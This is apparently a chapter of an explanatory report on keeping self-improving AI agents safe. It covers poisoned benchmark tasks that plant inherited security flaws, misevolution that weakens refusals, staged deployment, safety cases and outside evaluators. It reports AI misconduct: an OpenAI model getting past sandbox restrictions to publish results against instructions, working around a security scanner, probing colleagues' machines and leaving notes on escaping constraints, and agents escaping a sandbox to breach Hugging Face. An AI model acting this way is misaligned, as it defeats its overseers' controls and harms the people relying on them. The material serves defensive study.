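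Reading all the flagged transcripts at 10 minutes each would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two per 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People see about one in every one or two million transcripts through this channel. Staff also see agents' work when they assign tasks and judge the results, but at this scale people can't read most of what the agents do.

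### Automated review and its blind spots

Other models can review every action before it takes effect, and some evidence suggests that they catch real mistakes. In the Infinity Machine, two agents reported that the checking program the operator had given them was broken. A reviewing agent also found a 1,000-day error in the reference date for a possible planet's orbit, and Ganesan corrected it. No human team could read a billion decisions a month, so without automated review, most decisions at Anthropic's scale would not be reviewed at all.

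A reviewing model may miss the same things as the model it reviews. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful changes get past both. If they have the same blind spots, 10% still do, and the second review makes people more confident without catching anything more. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The Infinity Machine's reversed score got past every automated check, and a different foundation model might not have helped, because the gap was in what the checks covered.

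A group can measure some of this by planting known harmful changes, just as it would plant gamed solutions to test an inspector. People should also read a random sample of transcripts that the monitor did not flag, because reading only flagged ones reveals its false alarms but not its misses. If 300 random transcripts contain no serious fault, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at a 1% rate a sample of that size would contain at least one fault about 95% of the time. That is weak assurance when the agents produce millions of transcripts, and it depends on the reader recognizing the fault.

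Outsiders could run these tests too. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators would be well placed to plant faults that neither the monitors nor the staff expect.

A small group can also slow the loop down. If its reviewer has ten hours a week and needs an hour per version, the system can adopt at most ten versions a week. It can keep testing others in the sandbox, but only approved versions should become parents, or the reviewer will soon face a long chain of edits that nobody has read. This will slow progress somewhat, and a company racing its competitors may not accept that. For an experiment with one server and a modest budget, it is probably the cheapest way to prevent what *Hyperagents* warns about.

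## Checking for poisoned tasks and lost safety across generations

Later versions of an agent inherit the edits made to earlier ones, so the final version may be unsafe even if the original was safe. A harmful edit may come from tasks that someone has tampered with, or it may arise without an attacker as the loop optimizes for a higher score.

### Poisoned tasks

In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compromised version of a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. His version added a hidden back door to a chosen program and passed the same behaviour on to any new compiler it compiled. Someone could read every line of the new compiler's source code, find nothing wrong, and still end up with the back door.

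In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno ask whether a self-improving coding agent can pass on a flaw in a similar way. In their scenario, the attacker controls only the benchmark tasks that the agent uses to improve, and can't change the agent or its foundation model. The attack succeeds if the agent later writes insecure code in response to ordinary requests.

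The experiments covered the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents. The main experiment used two matched sets of five programming tasks, one clean and one poisoned. The poisoned set pushed agents towards code that doesn't check a website's security certificate, which leaves a program unable to tell the real site from an impostor. Each Darwin Gödel Machine condition had two runs of 12 generations, while the other systems ran for four or five generations. Afterwards, an evolved agent from each run solved ten held-out tasks that gave no reason to skip the check, three times each.

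| System and foundation model | Insecure solutions per run after poisoned tasks | After clean tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified), gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 of 30 | 0 and 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified), Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 of 30 | 0 and 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 of 30 | Not reported |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 of 30 | 0 and 0 of 30 |
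| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 (one run) | Not reported |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 of 30 | 0 and 0 of 30 |

The 30 solutions from a run all come from the same agent, so counting runs gives a better measure of the evidence than counting solutions. Seven of the 11 poisoned runs produced a contaminated agent, and none of the eight clean runs did. In all seven, the contaminated agent was the one a user would have taken at the end of the run.

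The flaw also appeared in larger tasks, such as installing a package, where connecting to a website was a minor detail. Contaminated agents wrote insecure code in 10 to 15 of 15 attempts, depending on the system and the wording. Their programs still completed the task, so a test that checks only whether the program works would have passed them.

### What limited the attack

The Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the attack under its standard instructions. Those instructions are to improve general coding ability, and in early trials the system never built the kind of task-specific tool that could carry the flaw. Roesner and Kohno rewrote the instructions to study the later steps of the attack, but the attacker in their scenario couldn't have made that change. The original instructions were meant to discourage overfitting, so the protection was probably accidental. The other two systems have more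 open-ended instructions and needed no change.

Many combinations of flaw and model also failed. The researchers first tried five kinds of flaw on the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, but only two passed their early tests, and one of those mostly failed in full runs. The gpt-oss-120b model built an insecure tool in one run but never used it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its tools secure by default in the modified Darwin Gödel Machine but picked up the flaw in both other systems, so a model's good behaviour in one scaffold is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

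The researchers used what they learned to find other flaws that did carry over. After poisoned tasks encouraged them to skip a check on digital signatures, the three systems wrote insecure code in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 attempts each, which their starting agents had never done.

Every task in a poisoned set pushed towards the same flaw. For most groups, the more realistic threat is a few poisoned tasks hidden in a large benchmark such as SWE-bench, and whether these would have the same effect is still unknown.

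The Self-Improving Coding Agent had three model-based reviewers for every proposed change, and they let the insecure instructions through. In one run, the agent called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and suggested a safer version, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose only job was to veto insecure changes. It approved the first insecure change, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and half of the held-out solutions were insecure. In the next generation it required a safer version, and all the held-out solutions were secure. A veto would be harder to bypass with such reasoning if it ignored the benchmark score or if a program enforced it.

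### Clean tasks often don't clean the agent

A group that discovers a poisoned benchmark might simply replace it and let the agent keep improving. Roesner and Kohno tried this with one contaminated agent from each system.

| Tasks used for further improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 of 30 insecure | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
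| The matching clean tasks | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| A general security benchmark, with a certificate task added | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalize this flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The clean tasks didn't help because an agent that skips the certificate check can still solve them. The security benchmark did penalize this flaw, but its certificate task was worded so generally that the agent often solved it without skipping the check, which left little pressure to remove the flaw.

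Only the tasks written for this particular flaw made a large difference, and writing them requires knowing the flaw in advance. Even with those tasks, Hyperagents was the only system that deleted the insecure instruction. The Self-Improving Coding Agent kept a milder form of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine built a secure tool but also kept the insecure one. Each condition was continued only once, so these results show that contamination can last, but not how often it does. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists the duration and recurrence of inherited failures among the field's open problems.

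### Losing safety without an attacker

Agents can also become less safe while improving on ordinary tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured this in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

The memory result matters most for scaffold experiments. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving SWE-bench tasks and saving the strategies it learned to memory. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in memory. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights never changed, so text that a scaffold adds can be enough to weaken a model's refusals.

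Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. This easy change recovered a little over a quarter of the loss.

A workflow can make a system less safe even when its code looks harmless to a reviewer. After 20 rounds of optimization on ordinary programming problems, one system produced three answers to each request and then chose among them, which is a standard method for improving accuracy. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the choosing step tended to pick detailed answers, which in this case were also more harmful.

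Systems that retrain their own weights tend to lose safety gradually. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed three models through 500 steps of self-training by two methods. Refusal rates fell from 96–99% to around 70–75%. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, extra safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

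Memory can also cause a sudden loss of safety. A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it had learned to connect refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed. Testing only the first few versions would have missed this.

Self-improvement may not be the cause of every difference between a first and a last version. *SEABench* (2026) points out that earlier studies of self-evolving agents had not ruled out chance or other causes for particular failures. The service agent's case is more convincing than a comparison of first and last versions alone, because its logs record what it learned and when.

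### When a good shortcut becomes unsafe

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* examines programs that carry out requests only when the user has permission. Foundation models repeatedly rewrote these programs to make them cheaper to run. A simulator recorded every action independently. A program counted as fully correct only if it also completed the permitted requests, so it could not meet that standard by refusing everything.

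A program can save money by remembering that a user has permission and rechecking only when the user's access token changes. This worked until the researchers added a rule that let permission be withdrawn elsewhere without changing the token. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had been optimizing, 22 then acted without permission, although they had passed every earlier test. The original programs, which checked every time, stayed correct.

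Detecting the failure didn't always end it. The researchers compared old scores with fresh ones in 48 runs that used code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, another evolutionary system. In 22 of them, selection based on old scores kept unsafe programs even though the archive contained a correct alternative. When the researchers rescored the archives and continued the search, all 48 runs ended with programs that passed the main tests. On a separate set of tests with new combinations of events, three runs still ended with unsafe programs, compared with 25 without rescoring.

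Many loops keep the current version when every proposed replacement fails. In each of 14 cases where the current program and both proposals failed, this rule left an unsafe program running, while returning to the original restored safety.

Repairs also worked better when models edited the original program instead of the current code. After six generations, 14 of the 42 unsafe programs were still unsafe when models edited the current code, compared with one when they edited the original. Much of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point. Even with these stronger models, some unsafe versions would have run before the repair was ready.

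The safeguards reduced savings somewhat. Across 288 runs, the least restricted method for cutting costs saved 60.9%, but only 193 of its final programs were fully correct. Running all the tests from the start saved 43.4%, and every final program was correct. Returning to a validated earlier version after a failure did about as well. These figures exclude the cost of testing. When each version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than it saved, but at 100 batches the total, including tests, was about 63–65% of the original cost.

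These were artificial tasks with reliable tests. In simulated airline and retail conversations, the researchers found no clear evidence that self-improvement made unauthorized actions more common. Losing safety is therefore a possibility worth testing for, but not inevitable.

### A safety routine for each generation

Before the first run, the group should record where every task came from and compare its copy of each task with the original publisher's. A standard security scanner can check the reference solutions, and later the solutions that earned the agent points. Roesner and Kohno expect such tools to catch the certificate flaw easily. The group should also check what each task's container includes. Both Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine left hidden answers in the task repositories' history, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found some of them before the researchers removed that history.

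For a small benchmark, these checks might take a day. A large one would need automated scans, with people reading a sample. The checks would miss a subtle flaw in the publisher's own copy, or anything harmful that enters later through the agent's notes or tools. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes 40 attack case studies in which a scanner blocked only one, while changes that entered through self-improvement bypassed the scanner and persisted in all 40. The researchers chose those cases, so this isn't a general success rate. Still, the scan should at least cover what the agent writes for its successors.

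Next, the fixed core should run the same safety test on every new version before it can become a parent. The test should include harmful requests that the agent should refuse and ordinary coding tasks whose solutions a scanner can check. It should also include tasks in which permissions change partway through, and legitimate requests to catch an agent that refuses everything. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends adding past failures and incidents to such a test. The original agent should also run each added case so the comparison stays fair.

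A short test can catch a frequent flaw if it includes relevant tasks, but it is likely to miss a rare one. In the signature experiment, the least affected system wrote insecure code in 15 of 48 attempts. If each attempt independently carried that risk, a test with ten relevant tasks would have about a 2% chance of missing the problem. The same test would have about an 82% chance of missing a flaw that appears in 2% of solutions.

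A test with 100 cases, run three times on each of 80 versions, requires 24,000 attempts. This is affordable if most cases are short questions, but less so if they are full software tasks. The group can save money by running a short test on every version and a longer one on any version about to replace the one in use. The group should also keep some safety cases out of the loop for a final audit, as with other held-out tasks.

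The original agent is the fixed reference for every result. The self-trained models above lost about 25 points over 500 steps, an average of 0.05 points per step. A practical test could not detect a change that small between consecutive versions, but it could easily detect a 25-point gap from the original.

Small differences in refusal rates need retesting. If the original agent refuses 97 of 100 harmful requests and a new version refuses 93, the difference is four percentage points, with a standard error of about three. Running both agents again on more requests takes more compute but helps distinguish a real loss of safety from chance. It also shows whether a change in the foundation model or the test environment has affected both agents.

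The group should compare individual cases as well as averages. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that a net gain can hide cases that the previous version handled correctly but the new one gets wrong. It recommends carrying regression tests from one generation to the next to check that earlier abilities and safety margins still hold. Nobody has yet tested its recommendations over several generations of a self-improving robot. Comparing a new version with the original will not reveal faults that the original already had.

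If a version fails, the group should stop using it immediately, even if no replacement is ready. It can switch to the most recent ancestor that passes the current tests, or pause the system if none does. Even the original may be unsafe under new rules. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* describes an experiment in which a new requirement made every stored program fail, including the original. Pausing prevented unauthorized actions, and 23 of the 24 runs had a working repair after one generation.

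Before restarting, the group has to remove the suspect tasks and restore the agent's memory along with its code. Restarting can lose much of the run's progress, because contamination may begin early. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents runs where Roesner and Kohno report the timing, the insecure instruction appeared within the first three generations, so a clean ancestor would have been very close to the original agent. If some later improvements are worth saving, the group can add them back one at a time and repeat the safety test after each. This takes longer than copying the latest version but makes the flaw less likely to be missed.

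## Moving from the sandbox to supervised use

Passing every safety test qualifies a version to be a parent in the next cycle, but not to do real work. Liu and colleagues ran the Mendel Gödel Machine in isolated containers with no network access and read-only access to the host's files. They write that any use beyond this setting needs a new review of the execution boundary, which limits what the agent's commands can affect.

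Damage inside a sandbox matters little, because the outer loop will destroy the environment anyway. In supervised use, the agent needs real permissions, such as permission to change code that other people depend on. It also handles private information and text from strangers, some of whom may want to mislead it, whereas benchmark tasks are mostly public and fixed. Mistakes also last longer. Liu and colleagues warn that if a self-modifying agent has access to production systems or outside services, an unintended change could spread in ways that are hard to audit or reverse.

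Skill doesn't always carry over to new tasks either. Liu and colleagues tested an agent that a rival method, HGM, had improved from 50.8% to 77.9% on a set of Polyglot tasks. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, which has larger codebases and harder problems, the agent scored 13.3%, while the version it started from scored 16.7%. Their own agent improved to 26.7% on that sample, still far below its 93.2% on Polyglot. Safety tests have the same limitation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is "very difficult" to get results that mean much outside the settings tested.

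### Four stages of access

A small software team might want its evolved coding agent to fix bugs in a web application. The team can widen the agent's access in stages, using evidence from each stage to decide whether to move to the next.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to start | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy on recorded tasks | Work on old bug reports inside the sandbox | The version passed the acceptance gate and the safety test; someone has removed private data from the recordings | It tries to leave the sandbox, fakes a result, or makes more serious errors than the original agent |
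| Suggestions only | Read new bug reports and propose patches, which a person applies | It beats the original agent on recorded tasks, with no unexplained serious error | A harmful patch gets past review, or text in a bug report diverts the agent from its task |
| Limited actions with approval | Open a branch or run tests, after a person approves each action | Reviewers caught harmful patches planted among the suggestions; the agent's credentials cover only the listed actions and expire | It does something nobody approved, or reviewers start to miss planted cases |
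| Wider actions with monitoring | Act alone where the team can undo the result; still ask before publishing, deleting, spending money or contacting outsiders | A long clean record; a monitor that caught staged violations; a rehearsed stop and rollback | Nobody can quickly show that a serious alert is false, or the monitor stops working |

For the recorded tasks, the agent gets the code as it stood when each bug was reported, and reviewers compare its patch with the one the team eventually used. Each task should run several times, because the agent may approach it differently each time. Recorded tasks don't react to the agent's actions, so reviewers can't use them to see what happens when, for example, the agent's test run slows down a server that customers are using.

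A person who applies an agent's suggested patch also gives it their own permissions, so this arrangement is less safe than it seems. Roesner and Kohno's contaminated agents wrote working programs that skipped a security check, an omission that a hurried reviewer can easily miss. The agent's patches should go through at least the same scanner and tests as everyone else's.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. As with a sample of transcripts, after 300 approved actions without a serious fault, the true fault rate could still be close to 1%. At that rate, an agent taking 200 actions a day on its own could cause two serious faults a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean actions, or 250 hours of approvals at 30 seconds each. Even that figure assumes that actions are independent, and those within one session aren't. Few small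 teams will do that much review, and people who approve thousands of harmless actions soon stop reading them. The last stage therefore has to depend mainly on limiting the damage a fault can do, which is why irreversible actions still need approval.

Stopping also has to work without the agent's cooperation. 程 reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual projects don't have to build their own stop mechanism. A small team can get a similar effect by setting the relay that holds the model's access key to reject further calls, and by revoking the agent's other credentials.

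After a stop, the team should add the failure to its recorded tasks and send the agent back to the first stage. The team should also review the agent again if it gets new permissions, a new kind of data or a different foundation model, even if the scaffold hasn't changed.

### Whether the deployed copy may change itself

This evidence applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. If the agent keeps editing itself in use, the team will soon be running a version it never approved. A sensible default is to freeze the deployed copy by making its code, prompts and tools read-only and checking at every start that their hash matches the tested version's. The team should also keep the foundation model at the tested version where the provider allows it, since a model update can also change the agent's behaviour.

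Memory is harder to freeze, because people want an agent to remember their project. But an agent with a growing memory isn't really frozen, since saved strategies alone weakened refusals in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. One compromise is to let the agent keep notes during a task and erase them afterwards, unless a person has approved them for the next version.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* cites a Reuters report that a model deployed internally at OpenAI left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. Erasing an agent's memory after each task would remove any notes kept there, but not notes saved elsewhere.

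Improvement can continue in the sandbox while the frozen copy is in use. The team can add records of real work to the tasks that guide the search, but these records need the same checks as a downloaded benchmark, because anyone who can file a bug report can then influence what the next version learns. Any new version the search produces starts again at the first stage.

A frozen agent repeats its mistakes until the next release, but that seems acceptable for now. To let a deployed copy adopt its own changes, a team would need an automatic gate with a long record of good decisions. Ganesan's gate has evaluated only one real change, which it rejected, and the image classifier that Wu and colleagues tested went through only two gate decisions.

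### OpenAI's long-horizon model

Using a system only inside the organization that built it can be less cautious than it sounds, because employees often have more powerful access than the public. According to 程, OpenAI's staff can let internal models use the wider internet, Slack (a workplace chat service), code repositories and internal infrastructure. Transformer warns that a malicious insider or an intruder could misuse versions without the usual guardrails, and that a model helping to build its successor could quietly alter experiments or hide inconvenient results.

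The most useful public case is an OpenAI model that was designed to work on one problem for very long periods and disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited, monitored access, withdrew it after several incidents, and later restored it in limited form.

One incident happened on the NanoGPT speedrun, the training benchmark on which the model invented a new learning-rate schedule. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending about an hour getting past the sandbox's restrictions before publishing the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but couldn't undo the leak, because other participants had already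 seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak seems to have done little harm.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it worked around the scanner and told the user what it was doing. Each step could look acceptable alone, so a control that approves one action at a time can miss the purpose of the whole sequence.

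OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the full sequence of actions and can pause a session. The user then inspects the session and decides whether to continue. Letting the user decide helps with false alarms, but the user also wants the task finished. A serious alert should therefore also go to someone with no stake in the result.

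Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all low severity. Several weeks after access resumed, it had seen no serious circumvention.

That is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks it reran, what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught, how often it raised false alarms, or how much the staff used the model afterwards. OpenAI built the safeguards with these failures in mind, so the safeguards should work better on these failures than on new ones. It also notes that the model doesn't always misbehave in the same way when a task is rerun, which makes the comparison less exact.

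The severity ratings are debatable too. In one incident that the safeguards missed, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out. Neither seems to have caused much damage, but a reviewer who rated them by what could have happened might not have called them minor.

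According to OpenAI, limited access let it find problems its tests had missed, and the new safeguards worked better than the old ones on known failures. Nobody outside the company can tell how often new failures get past the new safeguards.

The Hugging Face breach in July shows the danger of protecting one stage better than another. It happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't prove that this deployment's safeguards failed. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep the release on time. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously but needs to move faster on security.

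Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI has since tested its expanded monitoring by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This too is the company's own test on a failure it already knew about.

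Some people object to learning by trial and error at all. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety framework before resigning, argues in Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* that advanced AI needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's objection is strong where one failure could be catastrophic, and staged access doesn't answer it there. The objection applies less to a coding agent that can only open branches in one repository, because its team can recover from a mistake and learn from it.

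### Making the safety case

Each move to wider access needs an argument that someone can check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that developers can also use one to decide whether to deploy a system internally.

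The case depends on the context as much as on the system. For the team with the web application, the claim might be that this version can open branches in one repository without approval. The evidence would include its record while approval was required, the results of the safety test and a rehearsal of stopping the agent. The team would also write down its assumptions, for example that opening a branch never triggers a release to customers. If someone later changes the release process so that opening a branch does trigger a release, the case fails even though the agent is the same.

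On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a procedure for approving and pausing training runs. A written safety case covers training for aligned behaviour, containment and live monitoring. A team member who didn't write it then looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently and prepares a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, read the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a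 priority alert in time. If a new security flaw may invalidate the case, every run that depends on it is paused under a plan prepared in advance.

A small group could adopt the dissent report almost unchanged, and it is probably the part that takes the least work. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI separately said it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to outside users.

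### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

The large companies also have rules for AI that speeds up AI development, and these rules mostly depend on what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

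For self-improvement, that version defines High as a model that gives every OpenAI researcher as much help, compared with 2024, as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign would be that models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

Anthropic's yardstick is a sustained doubling of the earlier pace of progress. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework have one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI development and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Companies revise these documents often. In August, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI was looking to change its framework.

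A twofold acceleration is harder to reach than it may sound. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

s = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

If writing code takes up half the time in AI research and AI makes coding eight times faster, the research as a whole goes about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer therefore doesn't establish that the company has crossed its threshold.

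Another problem with the yardstick is that nobody can confirm an acceleration is sustained until it has lasted for some time. By then the faster system has already been doing research for months, so a company needs earlier warning signs, such as how long agents work without correction and how often researchers reject their results.

These thresholds give little guidance for a small experiment. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold on one server won't double the pace of AI research, even if it is badly contained. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on its form. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series for the institute, Krystal Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development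 from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

For a small group, a system's configuration is a more useful starting point than its capability. A strong model in a sandbox, with a person approving every release, may need less protection than a weaker one that can put its own changes straight into use. Safeguards should get stronger when a system can change its weights, keep memory between tasks, hold real credentials or release its own successors, and especially when it can do several of these. A company needs to consider both configuration and capability, since a very capable model can be dangerous even in a cautious configuration.

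Some company rules do depend on the setting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risks of AI getting around oversight in some internal deployments. In *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Kumari reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further. He wants people to stay in the self-improvement loop and AI development to go only as fast as confidence in its safety allows. He also thinks today's voluntary frameworks could become mandatory standards, possibly with outside auditors.

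### Letting outsiders check

Under all of these rules, the developer decides whether it has crossed a threshold, whether its safeguards are good enough, and what to disclose. Transformer reports that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least 10 weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's work in mathematics.

The main response in 2026 has been to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to this on September 12, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Later that month, the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

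Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work and already had a business partnership with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

The arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, comes closer to what critics wanted. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or legally protected conversations, and they generally can't see model architecture. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow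 categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

The six-person team can't read everything, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that it will spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. The team's findings will be most useful if METR chooses what to examine and says what it left out.

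OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes their scope. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

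thezvi welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that this isn't the employee-level access Altman promised. The evaluators can't use Slack, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, for anything based on conversations with employees. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

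Three safety researchers called these terms unacceptable because the terms make it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. OpenAI had dismissed the three shortly before, and all of them had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says the researchers broke rules on sensitive information and that it didn't dismiss them for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

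Anthropic has given an outside team access on terms close to those it promised, while OpenAI has started with shorter, narrower projects. These arrangements are too new to show whether an evaluator's criticism will delay a model or change a company's decision. The August report on the Hugging Face breach shows that outsiders can publish uncomfortable findings, but METR and Redwood wrote it after the damage was done. Before giving its agent real permissions, a small group can arrange a similar review by giving someone from another organization the safety case, the logs and a written promise that they can publish any objections.

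## Deciding whether to publish the code

Outside evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. If the developer publishes the code, anyone can examine the experiment without asking. Anyone can also run the code for any purpose, and the developer can't take it back. Code is open source when anyone may run and modify it. Open-source code doesn't have to include a model's weights, and users of the self-improving systems discussed here must all supply their own foundation model.

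### What a release can contain

"The code" usually means several things that researchers could publish separately.

| Part | Someone reproducing the result | An auditor | Someone with harmful aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement loop | Needs it to repeat the search | Can check what the system was able to change | Could use it to improve an agent towards their own goal |
| Starting agent | Needs it as the baseline | Can see how much of the final skill was there at the start | Gains little, since better agents are already public |
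| Evolved agents | Can retest the final score without repeating the search | Can look for inherited flaws | Gets a finished tool without paying for the search |
| Logs and lineage | Can compare a new run with the original | Can look for cheating and trace bad edits | May find access keys left in by mistake |
| Task sets and scorer | Needs them for a comparable score | Can look for loopholes and leaked answers | Could circulate a poisoned copy |

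The loop is hard to keep secret, because a paper that explains the experiment mostly gives it away. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, printed theirs as a few lines of pseudocode. It begins with an "improver", a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some other program and returns the best one. The loop then gives the improver its own code to improve:

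I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here *I_t* is the improver after *t* rounds, *L* is the language model, and *û* is the average score on a set of tasks of the programs an improver produces. A competent programmer could rebuild this from the paper. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) gave the agent that designs other agents a framework of under 100 lines.

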